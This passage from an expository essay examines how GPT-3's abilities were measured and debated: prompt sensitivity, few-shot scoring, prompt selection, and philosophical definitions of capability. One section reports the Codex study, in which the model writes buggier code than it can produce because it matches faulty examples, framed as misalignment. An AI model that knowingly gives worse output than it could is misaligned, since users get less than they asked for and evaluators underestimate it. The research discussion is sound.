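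The juice stories are the best evidence for pattern completion. At temperature 0, GPT-3 wrote endings in which the drinker went to hospital after drinking bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant, but died after drinking grape juice. The harmless ingredient had the worst outcome, which suggests that the wording of the story mattered more than the ingredient. Marcus and Davis attributed this to phrases about death often following phrases like "You are very thirsty. So you drink it," but they did not search any training text to check. A human storyteller might also infer danger from the wording, since there is little reason to mention the blocked nose if the drink is safe.

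Marcus and Davis found a prompt that corrected the mistake. They wrote that some mixtures were dangerous and others fine, then gave both options, and GPT-3 output "safe". They did not accept this as proof of understanding, because a user can't know in advance which wording will work. Branwen replied that a failed prompt proves little about what a model can do, which makes the dispute about what counts as an ability.

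Defenders also had a selection problem, since treating GPT-3's best answer as its real ability is as questionable as treating its worst answer that way. A participant in *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?* asked GPT-3 some of the questions Marcus had used on GPT-2, in a scene where the physicist Stephen Hawking answers them. Asked how many cookies there are on three plates with one cookie each, "Hawking" said eight. GPT-3 then wrote the questioner's next line, which gave the correct answer of three. The participant concluded that GPT-3 knew more than it revealed. Another participant got a clever answer about imaginary "blargs" and "schminkies" on the first attempt and nonsense on several later ones, but still judged GPT-3 "perfectly capable of sophisticated logic".

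The blogger Scott Alexander later tried the article's six prompts on a newer version of GPT-3 and judged four of the answers unambiguously right, in a passage preserved on the wiki page *GPT-3*. The prompts had been public for some time by then, so this is weak evidence of general improvement. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, Davis (2022) reported further failures. He described his published results as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure", though representative of most of what he had run.

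### Mitchell's letter strings

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, ran a more systematic test in August 2020, and hers did include solved examples. In *Can GPT-3 Make Analogies?* (Mitchell, 2020), she used puzzles that Douglas Hofstadter had introduced in the early 1980s as a small model of human analogy-making. In a typical puzzle, abc changes to abd, and the solver has to say what pqr changes to. Most people answer pqs. For her doctorate, Mitchell had written Copycat, a program that solved such puzzles.

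In her first informal attempts, GPT-3 performed "abysmally". Others suggested putting spaces between the letters because of how GPT-3 divides text into tokens, and it then gave correct answers. She joked on Twitter that Copycat was toast, and some readers took her results as proof that GPT-3 had humanlike abilities. She thought that conclusion was unjustified and set up a proper test, running each prompt five times at temperature 0.7 and recording only the first line of each answer.

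| Puzzle | Solved examples | Answer people prefer | Times GPT-3 gave it, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance the last letter | 1 | i j l | 5 |
| Advance the last letter, longer string | 2 | r s t u v x | 0 |
| Advance the last letter, longer string | 3 | e f g h i j l | 5 |
| Advance the last group of letters | 1 | m m n n p p | 5 |
| Advance the last group, longer string | 2 | e e f f g g h h j j | 1 |
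| Advance the last group, larger groups | 3 | r r r r s s s s u u u u | 0 |
| Remove the letter that does not belong | 2 | x y z | 5 |
| Extend a pattern in the number of letters | 1 | j y y q q q q | 0 |

GPT-3 could not do the puzzles without a solved example. In one trial it answered, "It's a trick question." One example was enough when the new string had the same form as the one in the example, but usually not when the new string was longer.

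Additional examples convey something in the last-letter puzzles. One example with three letters does not show how to treat a string of seven, but examples of different lengths show that the rule applies to the end of any string. The fiftieth sum could not provide this kind of information. However, the grouped letters show no such improvement, and the strings changed along with the number of examples, so the effects of these two changes are hard to separate. Five runs of one prompt also measure how much GPT-3's answers vary by chance, not how it does on other puzzles of the same type.

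Mitchell concluded that GPT-3's performance was often impressive but unlike human analogy-making. She objected especially to its need for solved examples, because people make analogies without first studying other analogies. Its zero-shot failures are weak evidence of this difference, since it may not have identified the question as a puzzle with a letter string for an answer. Her better objection was that GPT-3 might have produced its correct answers by copying the pattern of the earlier ones, without using the first half of each puzzle. She had not tested for that.

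Later experimenters continued the argument with newer models. In 2023 a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* reported that GPT-3 could solve a broad range of analogy problems, including letter-string problems, without being given examples. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, found that GPT-3 failed on even the easiest variants they made of the letter-string problems. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) still described it as a matter of debate whether such models reason abstractly or rely too much on similarity to their training data.

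## New prompts and stricter tests in 2021

In 2020 both sides had argued from the GPT-3 paper's published scores. The next year, researchers examined what those scores measured. They found that some zero-shot scores were too low, because a better-worded prompt got much better answers without any examples. They also found that few-shot scores were too high as a measure of learning from a few examples, because researchers had used many more labelled examples to choose their prompts.

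### Translation without examples

In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) retested French-to-English translation on Babbage and Curie, two models from OpenAI's online service. OpenAI did not publish the models' sizes, so Reynolds and McDonell assumed that these were the versions with 6.7 billion and 13 billion weights from the GPT-3 paper.

They tested prompts in the paper's format and two prompts of their own. The "simple colon" prompt consisted of "French:" and the sentence to translate, with "English:" on the next line. The "master translator" prompt gave the French phrase, followed by "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English:". The table gives BLEU scores.

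| Prompt | Examples | Babbage (assumed 6.7 billion) | Curie (assumed 13 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper's format, published scores | 0 | 15.5 | 22.4 |
| Paper's format, published scores | 1 | 31.6 | 31.4 |
| Paper's format, published scores | 64 | 36.4 | 38.3 |
| Paper's format, rerun | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| Paper's format, rerun | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| Paper's format, rerun | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
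| Simple colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Simple colon | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Simple colon | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Master translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

With no examples, the colon prompt raised Curie's score to 33.3, 5.4 points higher than its score with ten examples in the paper's format. Adding ten examples to the colon prompt raised the score by only another 0.1 points.

In a follow-up blog post, *Language models are 0-shot interpreters*, the pseudonymous writer janus looked at why the paper's zero-shot prompt did so badly. janus noticed that in many failures the model produced a blank line or more French instead of attempting a translation. BLEU penalises output that is shorter than the reference translations, so a few such failures lower the score considerably. If Curie translated two-thirds of the text as well as it did with the colon prompt and left the rest blank, its score would fall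 from 33.3 to about 20, close to the 18.7 in the rerun. janus suspected that when the model did attempt a translation, it did about equally well with or without examples. According to nostalgebraist, who summarised the post in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), janus's experiment seemed to confirm this.

### Locating a task

Reynolds and McDonell argued that the examples in a prompt serve mainly for "task location", or picking out one of the many tasks that GPT-3 acquired in training. They concluded that the model often does not learn the task from the examples. nostalgebraist had suggested much the same the year before. If this is right, a task's name, a description or a layout that people use for translations should work as well as examples, provided it identifies the task equally well.

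They still saw uses for examples. Lists that repeat one operation on different items are common in ordinary text, so a language model can continue them. Examples may also be the best way to convey an unusual output format or a task that is hard to describe.

A single example lowered the colon prompt's score by more than five points on both models. When Reynolds and McDonell read the outputs, they found that the model had treated the example's content as relevant to the next sentence, as if the two belonged to one story, an error they called semantic contamination. Several unrelated examples make it clearer that each pair stands alone, and the scores recovered with ten. This explanation fits the scores, but Reynolds and McDonell did not report how often such errors occurred or compare related examples with unrelated ones.

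Reynolds and McDonell had little time or money and measured only one language pair on two models. They wrote that simple format changes could also improve many of the GPT-3 paper's worst zero-shot results, especially in question answering, but gave no figures for those.

Their reproduction also fell short of the published scores, mainly when the prompt contained examples. Curie scored 24.1 with one example, compared with 31.4 in the paper. The colon prompt therefore beat an unusually weak few-shot result, and its score of 33.3 is still five points below the published score with 64 examples. On Babbage, the colon prompt did not beat the rerun with ten examples, though the master translator prompt did. Reynolds and McDonell suggested that OpenAI might have changed its service or used unpublished settings. The models may also have been smaller than they assumed.

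Even with these caveats, the published zero-shot score understates how well a model could translate without examples. Curie scored almost 11 points higher with a prompt that contained no French-English pair, and the result is more impressive if Curie was smaller than assumed. But translation was a familiar task, and the one for which learning from the prompt was least plausible, so the result does not show what a model does with examples of an unfamiliar task.

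janus made a similar concession in a comment on nostalgebraist's post. The comment's writer refers to the follow-up post as "my blog post", and that post describes the research as what "we have found", so janus appears to be Reynolds or McDonell. The comment grants that GPT-3 is capable of meta-learning, but calls this perspective "often misleading, especially for some tasks like translation". janus reasoned that a model can't continue a long story coherently unless it takes account of what the story has revealed, such as a character's personality, and that using solved examples is a special case of this.

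The comment also reports a test in which GPT-3 sorted lists of five integers. It sorted 28% of the lists correctly when the prompt described the task in ordinary language, and 50% when the prompt contained ten examples. When the prompt had no examples but was written like Python documentation, it sorted 76%. The Python prompt contained no extra information about how to sort, so GPT-3 can't have improved by learning a method from it. nostalgebraist replied that GPT-3 may have no general sorting procedure, and may instead be averaging over many partly memorized programming tutorials that show short lists before and after sorting.

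These findings also complicate the paper's claim that larger models are better at in-context learning. janus compared few-shot prompts with zero-shot prompts and with a control prompt that gave no information about the task. In larger models, a larger share of the final performance came from the improvement between the control and the zero-shot prompt, and a smaller share came from the examples. Larger models were better at using examples, but they were also better at working out the task without them. nostalgebraist argued that people tend to credit all of a larger model's improvement to greater skill at the task, when part of it comes from better guesses about what the prompt's writer wants.

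### A prompt for comparing word meanings

GPT-3 had scored no better than chance on WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. A commenter in the 2020 forum debate reported that an engineer, Matt Brockman, had closed half the gap between GPT-3 and the best fine-tuned system by changing only the prompt.

The method split the task into steps. In a version from August 2020, GPT-3 first wrote a synonym for the word as used in each sentence. A second prompt then presented the two synonyms as the views of "Tom" and "Jerry" and asked whether they were basically saying the same thing. This version got about 69% of the development questions right.

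Brockman (2023), in *So It Turns Out that Davinci Has Always Been Able to Do...*, later tried a simpler form of the idea on the original GPT-3, which OpenAI sold under the name Davinci. Each of the ten examples in the prompt explained a word's two meanings before judging them. In one, French doors "admit" onto a yard, meaning they provide passage, while a man who "admitted" his errors took responsibility for them. GPT-3 wrote the same kind of explanation for each new pair of uses and then answered.

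It scored 60% with the examples written as plain text, and 57% and 55% when written as structured data or computer code. With the code prompt and no examples, it scored 47%. OpenAI's later versions of Davinci scored up to 69%, but Brockman warned that their training data might have included the test questions.

Even 60% on several hundred questions is too far above 50% to be luck. But it is only about five points better than the GPT-3 paper's own score on the development questions, and the best fine-tuned system scored 76.1% on the test set. The prompt also did more than identify the task, since it divided the problem in a way that a person had worked out. Once GPT-3 had written out the two meanings, they became part of its input, so it could compare two short definitions instead of two whole sentences.

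The result did not become widely known. Tabasi, Rezaee and Pilehvar (2022) still reported that no existing few-shot method, including GPT-3's, did meaningfully better than chance on WiC, even though Pilehvar had helped create the test.

### Training small models on 32 examples

Putting a few examples in a prompt may help only to a limited extent, and another option is to train a model on them. Timo Schick and Hinrich Schütze had done this in *It's Not Just Size That Matters*, where their small fine-tuned network slightly outscored GPT-3 on SuperGLUE.

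Their method, PET, begins with several wordings of a task, each with a gap for the network to fill. One wording for WiC is a question about whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and the network fills the gap with "yes" or "no". The researchers fine-tuned three copies of the network for each wording, used all the copies together to label up to 20,000 unlabelled questions, and trained a final network on those labels. A version that repeated the labelling over several rounds raised the network's SuperGLUE average on the development set by 2.7 points, to 76.8.

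PET had unlabelled questions and GPT-3 did not, but they don't explain PET's success. On three of the tasks, CB, RTE and MultiRC, the combined copies averaged 68.0 without the last stage, which used those questions, and the final network averaged 66.6. PET needed both the wordings and the labelled examples. It averaged 38.5 with the wordings alone, and ordinary fine-tuning on the examples without the wordings averaged 43.0.

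Schick and Schütze also directly compared training with prompting, using the same 32 examples. They used a network called XLNet because ALBERT, their main network, could not take in enough text to fit all 32 in a prompt.

| Task | Examples in the prompt | Fine-tuned with PET |
|---|---|---|
| CB (entailment, three labels) | 56.3% | 88.7% |
| RTE (entailment, two labels) | 49.5% | 60.4% |

The same examples improved performance much more when the researchers used them to change the weights than when they put them in the prompt. But XLNet was far smaller than GPT-3, and small models had also performed poorly with prompts in the GPT-3 paper, so the comparison does not show how much GPT-3 would have gained from the same training. Fine-tuning also raises the question of what counts as learning. Thirty-two examples are too few to teach a network what English sentences imply, so PET, like prompting,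 must have relied largely on what the network had acquired in pre-training.

PET's results varied with the choice of examples. Three random sets of 32 gave averages of 68.0, 63.2 and 67.6 on those three tasks. Brown and colleagues had told Schick and Schütze that the exact choice made little difference to GPT-3's results. Schick and Schütze suspected that this was because GPT-3 got less out of its examples than PET did.

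### Counting the examples used to choose a prompt

A model's few-shot score depends on the wording of the prompt, the number of examples and which examples are chosen. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, objected that researchers usually chose these using a large set of labelled examples. Perez and colleagues called this tuned few-shot learning and put the GPT-3 paper in that category, because OpenAI had tried different phrasings and numbers of examples to improve its development scores. Someone with that many labelled examples could have trained a model on them. In true few-shot learning, the examples in the prompt would be the only labelled data available for any purpose.

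To measure how much the extra labels helped, Perez and colleagues used LAMA, a test in which a model completes statements of fact, such as where Dante was born. It covers 41 kinds of fact, and earlier researchers had written or collected about 12 prompts for each. The team tested nine models, with between 82 million and 175 billion weights. They gave each model five solved examples and tried to pick the best prompt using only those five.

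They compared two standard methods of choosing. Cross-validation puts four of the examples in the prompt, measures how well the model predicts the answer to the fifth, and repeats this with each example left out in turn:

cross-validation score = average over i of −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, the other four examples)

Here xᵢ is a question and yᵢ its correct answer. The other method, minimum description length, adds the examples one at a time and measures how well the model predicts each answer before seeing it:

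description length = average over i of −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, examples 1 to i − 1)

In both cases, a lower number means the model gave the correct answers higher probabilities. Because the order of the examples can also change a model's answers, the researchers averaged each score over all 120 possible orders.

Both methods did only slightly better than picking a prompt at random. On average, the chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompt and closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best one. For the largest GPT-3 model, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice. In about one case in twenty, the prompt it chose did about 40% worse than average. Using more computation did not help much, nor did raising the number of examples to 40 in the models with up to 6.7 billion weights.

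Shah (2021), in *How we've overestimated few-shot learning capabilities*, gave a lower estimate from the same results. Shah put the difference between a random prompt and the best one at 5 to 6 points, of which the two methods recovered 1 or 2. By that estimate, typical few-shot scores on this test would be 3 to 5 points too high.

These figures cannot be used directly to correct the GPT-3 paper's scores. Perez and colleagues did not recalculate those scores, and choosing the best of 12 prompts is heavier tuning than trying a few values of K. nostalgebraist complained of almost the opposite, that OpenAI had used the first reasonable prompt that came to mind and so got poor results on tasks such as WiC. The paper's own account falls between the two, since its researchers tried several phrasings for WiC without finding a good one. Subtracting a few points would not erase the largest gains from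 examples, such as the 27 points on WebQuestions.

The problem also affected tasks outside LAMA and choices other than the prompt. On RTE, CB and WiC, Perez and colleagues chose among three or four prompts from the GPT-3 paper and from Schick and Schütze's work, and the chosen prompts were usually several points worse than the best. They then tested ADAPET, which was meant to improve on PET and also fine-tunes ALBERT on 32 examples. Its designers had used development data to decide when to stop training and how many words to hide from the network during training. ADAPET averaged 77.2 on SuperGLUE with the best of these settings, but 73.0 or 73.4, below PET, when the researchers chose them using only the 32 examples. PET's own score may be somewhat affected too. Schick and Schütze had reused settings from their earlier work without tuning them on SuperGLUE, but Perez and colleagues doubted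 that anyone could design such an elaborate method without using a larger set of labelled examples at some stage.

The same objection applies to improved zero-shot prompts. Someone who tries several wordings and keeps the one that gives the best answers is using knowledge of the right answers, even if the final prompt contains no examples. The colon prompt is so plain that it probably took little searching, but Brockman's two-step prompt for WiC is more elaborate. Perez and colleagues recommended that researchers report every prompt they considered and count every labelled example that influenced any choice.

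Perez and colleagues acknowledged that a better way to choose prompts might exist, and a promising one appeared the next year. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels* (2022) ranked prompts by mutual information, a measure of how much the model's answer depends on the question. A prompt ranks highly if the model gives confident answers that differ from one question to the next, so the ranking doesn't require knowing the correct answers. On the largest models in the study, this method closed 90% of the gap between the average prompt's accuracy and the best prompt's, and it picked the best prompt on three of eight datasets. Perez and colleagues had closed only 20 to 40% of the gap, though on different tasks. The comparison suggests that five labelled examples were a poor guide to a good prompt, but it doesn't suggest that finding one requires hundreds.

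Researchers with many labelled examples can use them to compute a prompt instead of writing one. Shah described a method called prompt tuning, which places trainable vectors before the input, where the words of a prompt would go. Gradient descent adjusts those vectors to improve the answers while the network's weights stay fixed. The method clearly outperformed prompts written by people, and at about 10 billion weights, the largest size tested, it did about as well as fine-tuning the whole network.

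## Whether an ability belongs to the model or to the model and its prompt

GPT-3's weights, and the function from text to predictions that they define, stayed the same while researchers tried out prompts. But the new prompts cast doubt on the answers to questions such as "Can this model translate French?" The function gives a definite output for every text, but a task such as translation doesn't determine which text to give the model. The same French sentence can go into thousands of different prompts, and the translation retests of 2021 had shown that results depend heavily on which one a researcher picks.

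Researchers had mostly overlooked this problem with fine-tuning, because they took a fine-tuned model's test score as its ability. GPT-3, with the same weights, had several scores on the same task depending on the prompt, and there was no convention for choosing among them.

### Every score is a lower bound

A model's score on a task depends on three things:

score = S(θ, π, r)

Here θ is the model's weights. The prompting method π is a rule for turning each test question into a prompt, including any instruction and demonstrations. The scoring rule r specifies how a program gets an answer from the model's probabilities and how it marks that answer. S is the average score over all questions of the relevant kind.

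One way to define the model's ability is as the best score that its weights can produce with any allowed prompting method:

A(θ) = max S(θ, π, r), over all π in Π

where Π is the set of allowed methods. Since A is a maximum, S(θ, π, r) ≤ A(θ) for every method in the set, so any one score is only a lower bound on the ability. On this definition, GPT-3's three different scores on WebQuestions don't conflict. Together they show that its ability is at least 41.5%, and they set no upper limit.

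Comparisons between models become less reliable, because each score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. A model that scores below another with the same prompt may still be the more capable one, and a different prompt might reverse the result.

The way an answer is chosen from the model's outputs can also hide an ability. A participant in the forum discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* pointed out that at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable next token, it can give the same wrong answer every time even though another way of sampling would almost always give the right one. Suppose the right answer begins with a token of probability 0.45 and then continues with certainty, while a wrong first token has probability 0.55 and leads to ten equally probable answers. At temperature 0, the model will choose the wrong token. Sampling 20 complete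 answers and keeping the most probable will almost always return the right one, because it has a probability of 0.45 and each wrong answer has only 0.055.

nostalgebraist gives a real example in *larger language models may disappoint you*. OpenAI researchers had reported that models with 100 million weights took every president to be George Washington, and that models needed about 3 billion weights to get the order right. nostalgebraist gave the GPT-2 models a list of presidents with their dates in office and looked at the predictions for each next name. The smaller models gave the right name a low probability, but it was often among their ten likeliest guesses. They may simply have memorised such lists, so the result doesn't show that they understood a question about "the second president". It does show that they had stored more about the order than their first guesses revealed.

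A measured score can also be too high, because it comes from a limited number of questions. A model that guesses on 100 yes-or-no questions gets 50 right on average, but the best of 1,000 prompts can be expected to get about 66 right if the guesses vary independently from prompt to prompt. To use that prompt's score as a lower bound, the researcher has to retest the prompt on new questions.

### Branwen's maxim and the dispute over fixed power

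Branwen (2020) had already stated the asymmetry in *GPT-3 Creative Writing*: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." He cared about whether any prompt worked. He compared a failed prompt to an IQ test given to a child who dislikes the examiner, since the child can easily fail on purpose but is unlikely to do very well by accident.

Branwen blamed most of GPT-3's failures on its short context window, a poor prompt, the way it divides text into tokens, or random sampling. He would consider whether language models could not do the task only after ruling these out. For example, he said GPT-3's arithmetic improved "enormously" when the numbers contained commas, because the commas changed the tokens. A comma carries no information about how to add, so GPT-3 must have had more arithmetic ability in its weights than the format without commas showed.

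Branwen, who thought that GPT-3 had learned to learn, also argued that its fixed weights were not "the real GPT-3" but a kind of compiler that uses each prompt to create a temporary model made of activations. This seems to conflict with his maxim. If each prompt creates a new model, a success belongs to that temporary model, but if the knowledge was present all along, the success belongs to the weights. The two ideas are compatible if having an ability means that some prompt can turn the weights into a temporary model that succeeds, which is close to the definition of A(θ).

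In 2021 Branwen applied the maxim in a disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI. Yudkowsky had treated GPT-3's power as fixed once it was trained. Branwen took him to be contrasting GPT-3 with game-playing programs such as AlphaZero, which play better with more computing time to search through possible moves. He granted that GPT-3 had no obvious equivalent of this search, but noted that people kept finding ways to get more out of it, such as sampling many answers and keeping the best, chaining prompts together, or having it work through a math problem step by step. In his view, these successes showed that GPT-3 "always had those capabilities".

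That conclusion fits some of his examples better than others. A prompt that asks for intermediate steps uses only the model and some extra computation. He also mentioned systems that run code written by a model and keep the programs that work, where the ability belongs partly to the software that checks the programs. Another example, summarising whole books, involved further training, which changed the weights. The two men were also talking about different quantities. For a given set of allowed methods, A(θ) is fixed when training ends, as Yudkowsky's description implies. The best score anyone had found rose afterwards, and the range of methods that people were willing to count grew.

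Both halves of the maxim need some qualification. Repeated failure is evidence that a model rarely succeeds with a particular prompt. By the rule of three, a statistical rule of thumb, if a model fails n independent attempts in a row, its chance of success on each is probably below 3/n. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of reasoning models, uses this rule to separate tasks that a model effectively cannot solve from those it can solve reliably within a limited computing budget. Its cut-off for the first group is a success probability of about 2.3%, which corresponds to roughly 130 failures in a row. The calculation applies only to the conditions tested, so it can't predict how the model would perform with a different prompt.

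Branwen himself reported a failure that random sampling could not explain. He tested GPT-3 on parity, deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s, and looked at the probabilities of the two answers instead of sampled answers. They stayed almost exactly 50:50 however many examples he added. A prompt that had GPT-3 count step by step might still have worked, but the unchanged probabilities are much better evidence of inability than a few wrong answers.

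Success with a particular prompt can also mislead. People had ridiculed GPT-3 for giving serious answers to nonsense questions, and its defenders found that it could reject them if the prompt invited it to reply "yo be real". Davis tried a version of this prompt with three more examples and the option to answer "I don't know". GPT-3 sometimes answered "Yo be real" to meaningful questions, and it answered "I don't know" to many easy ones. When Davis went back to the original prompt, which did not offer "I don't know", GPT-3 answered those easy questions wrongly. Rejecting nonsense is therefore weak evidence that a model can recognise it, unless the test also includes meaningful questions.

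### The case against measuring ability with prompts

nostalgebraist agreed that prompts can hide a great deal of what a model knows, but drew a different conclusion. If prompting is so unreliable, few-shot scores are a poor guide to what a model can do, and they are also a poor basis for claims that larger models are much more intelligent. The essay was an unfinished draft, and nostalgebraist no longer endorsed all of it by the time it appeared.

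Its main comparison is between GPT-3 and a mouse in a maze. Food at the end of the maze gives the mouse a reason to use whatever sense of direction it has. GPT-3's training rewarded only accurate prediction of text, so the model has to reproduce a writer's confusion to predict that writer well.

nostalgebraist proposed what the essay calls "ecological evaluation", in which training supplies the equivalent of food. A researcher can fine-tune the model on the task, train a new output layer on top of it, or make it the language component of an agent that learns from rewards. Strict critics would object that changing the weights may add the ability that the test is supposed to detect. nostalgebraist doubted that this mattered much, because researchers had obtained the benefits of full fine-tuning by adjusting only the bias terms, the constants that a network adds at each layer. Such small adjustments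 seem more likely to strengthen existing patterns than to create new ones, though they do not prove that nothing new was learned.

On many tasks, GPT-3 with prompts had done only about as well as the far smaller BERT-Large. Either GPT-3 was far more capable than its few-shot scores suggested, or the extra size had improved it very little. nostalgebraist first wrote that nobody knew which was true and that no amount of prompting could settle it. In a note added in November 2021, nostalgebraist partly withdrew this because P-tuning, which trains part of the model's input much as prompt tuning does, had made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size on SuperGLUE. nostalgebraist knew of no such result for a model as large as GPT-3.

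The essay also objects to the search for better prompts. Someone who rewrites a prompt after reading the model's errors contributes their own knowledge of language and the task, so the final score belongs to a "(human + machine) super-system". Researchers may also spend more effort on prompts for large models than for small ones, which would exaggerate the effect of size. Still, nostalgebraist accepted that if one prompt worked on every variation of a task, the model must really know how to do it.

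Even a reliable score can hide different kinds of failure. A student who gets half the questions right on a mathematics test may know half the material. nostalgebraist thought that language models often fail in other ways. A model might be able to solve every problem but fail at random, or fail when a question says "solve for X" instead of "find X". It might also repeat a mistake because a student who made it once would probably make it again. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) illustrates part of this problem with a constructed example. A model that solves nine of ten tasks on every attempt scores 90%. Its score can fall to 60% because it can no longer solve three of those tasks, or because it solves each of the nine on some of four attempts but none on all four. In the second case, the model is less reliable but can still do all nine tasks.

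After reading tens of thousands of samples, nostalgebraist had stopped thinking of models as "knowing a fact" or "mastering a skill". janus reached a similar view from the list-sorting test, in which GPT-3's success depended heavily on the form of the request. janus wrote that GPT-3 had evidently learned a pattern for sorting but did not act as if it had a central repertoire of skills to use with any prompt. The maximum A(θ) exists whether or not there is such a repertoire. But if success depends unpredictably on wording, a high maximum is little help in predicting how the model will respond to the next prompt.

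### How the Codex paper separated "cannot" from "does not"

A model trained to write code, such as OpenAI's Codex, may write faulty code because it can't do better or because it is matching faulty code in its prompt. OpenAI's researchers regarded the second case as a failure of alignment, meaning that the model does something other than what its user wants, and they expected such problems to persist or worsen as models improved. To identify these cases, they had to establish that Codex could have written better code, so they needed a definition of ability.

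The appendix of *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) calls a model capable of a task if it has the "(possibly latent) capacity" to perform it. A model qualifies if someone can get it to do the task through prompt engineering, fine-tuning on much less data than pre-training used, "model surgery", or any other technique that "harnesses capabilities latent in the model rather than adding new capabilities". It also qualifies if it is capable of another task that requires this one.

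A model is misaligned if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, even though it can produce A and can tell whether the user wants A or B.

The researchers tested this on 158 programming problems. They put three solved problems before each new one, with either correct solutions or solutions containing subtle bugs that still let a program run, such as starting a count one place too late. These examples never included the problem to be solved. A third version had no examples. Codex wrote better code after correct examples than after buggy ones or none, and the gap between correct and buggy examples grew with model size. An instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little.

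In the notation above, the score with correct examples is a lower bound on A(θ), so the lower score after buggy examples can't be the limit of what the weights allow. The researchers thought it unlikely that the model did worse merely because buggy code was unfamiliar, since its training data from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, included plenty of poor code. The other half of their case, that Codex could tell what the user wanted, was weaker because it rested on the assumption that Codex could easily be fine-tuned to recognise the instruction to write correct code.

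The definition uses the word "capabilities" to explain what being capable means, so researchers can't use it to decide whether a technique has drawn out an ability or added one. Its conditions are also only sufficient, so researchers can't conclude that a model is incapable when it fails to meet them.

### Competence and performance

Linguists had long distinguished competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is using it successfully. A person who can recognise forged vases may fail to do so in bad light without losing the ability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) applies this distinction to AI and takes its definition of capability from the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024). Under that definition, a system can do something if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried".

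Harding and Sharadin began with a simpler definition that they thought most researchers already used. By that definition, a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under at least one set of conditions, including a prompt. This is essentially the maximum A(θ) with a threshold. They objected that a model can succeed by coincidence. If a prompt says to output 57 whatever the question, and the question is 23 + 34, the model answers correctly without adding the numbers.

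They therefore counted only outputs best explained as attempts at the task. This doesn't require a model to have intentions. In the behavioural test they proposed, the output should change when a relevant part of the input changes, and stay the same when an irrelevant part does. If the prompt is "what is 23 + 34?", a model that is adding should give a new answer when 23 becomes 24, and the same answer when the question becomes "what is the sum of 23 and 34?" The output from the prompt that dictates 57 fails the first half of the test. An evaluator discards outputs that fail, then checks whether the remaining attempts reliably succeed under some conditions.

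On this account, demonstrations can raise a score by getting the model to attempt the intended task instead of another. The blank lines that a GPT-3 model produced in the translation tests would not count as attempts, so they would not count against its ability to translate. By contrast, asking for step-by-step reasoning makes an attempt more likely to succeed. Harding and Sharadin treated a fine-tuned network as a new model, but accepted that if a little fine-tuning produces an ability, this is indirect evidence that the original model had it.

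The test has limits that they acknowledged. If an evaluator discards most of the outputs, the few attempts left are weak evidence. In translation, almost any change to the input is relevant, so it is hard to check that irrelevant changes make no difference. Safety evaluators who report that a model cannot do something dangerous face a related problem, because a prompt they did not try might have led the model to attempt the task and succeed.

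Later work has not settled on one definition of capability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes a capability as a hidden property that, when compared with the difficulty of each item, explains and predicts success across tasks. That is a stronger claim than saying that some prompt works, and it would be hard to defend for a model whose failures were as erratic as nostalgebraist described. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) instead defines capability as what a system can do "under a stated evaluation protocol". On that definition, GPT-3 had one capability with no demonstrations and another with 64, and there is no further fact about which was its real capability. This makes capability easy to measure, but evaluators would have to compare several protocols before they could say that Codex wrote worse code than it was able to write.

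### What a prompt may carry

The most serious objection to defining ability by the best prompt is that a prompt can supply the ability itself, most simply by containing the answer. A similar problem arises when answers are stored inside a machine. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) describe the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary system, now called Blockhead, which converses like an adult by looking up replies that its programmers prepared for every possible question. They compare it to a student who copies from an answer key found online. They argue that language models are more than this, but the example shows why right answers alone don't establish an ability, wherever the answers came from.

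Researchers can keep most answers out of the prompt by fixing the prompting method before they draw the test questions. GPT-3's context window was too small to hold the answers to every two-digit addition problem, so a fixed prompt that works on a random sample of these problems must do more than list answers.

A prompt that contains a method is harder to exclude. Suppose it explains every step of column addition, including when to carry. The model's answers would change with the numbers and stay the same when the question was reworded, so they would pass Harding and Sharadin's test. This would show that the model could follow a written procedure, which is a real ability, but not that it had learned to add in training. Branwen thought that a model that follows instructions and has external memory could in principle run any computer program. If so, and if Π has no limit, a reliable enough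 model would count as able to do every task for which someone can write a program. The definition would no longer distinguish between tasks the model had learned and tasks a person had explained to it.

Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, compares systems that are allowed the same fixed amount of outside information. A hint about a chess position reduces the work left to do, so a fair comparison between two chess programs has to limit hints as well as computing time. Sunehag also requires the evaluator to state what the system includes. If the system is the model alone, everything in the prompt is outside information. If it also includes a program that writes prompts and checks answers, the prompts that program writes are the system's own work, but a hint from a person is still outside help.

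Brockman's prompts for WiC show why the boundary matters. In the version with "Tom" and "Jerry", the second prompt contained synonyms that GPT-3 had written itself. If the system is the model alone, those synonyms are outside information, and the improved score is evidence about GPT-3. If the system is the whole procedure, it produced the synonyms itself, but it also includes the division into steps, which a person devised, so the score is evidence about GPT-3 plus Brockman's method.

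An allowance measured only in tokens would not be enough, because an answer may take one token, while 64 translated sentences take hundreds and give little information about how to translate the next one. The limit has to account for what the text contributes to the task, which is difficult to measure. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, partly addresses this difficulty by breaking a task into steps and measuring success on a step separately in three conditions: with no help, with correct results from the earlier steps, and with false results. If a model fails a step unaided but succeeds when given correct results, it can do that step, and its problem lies in an earlier one.

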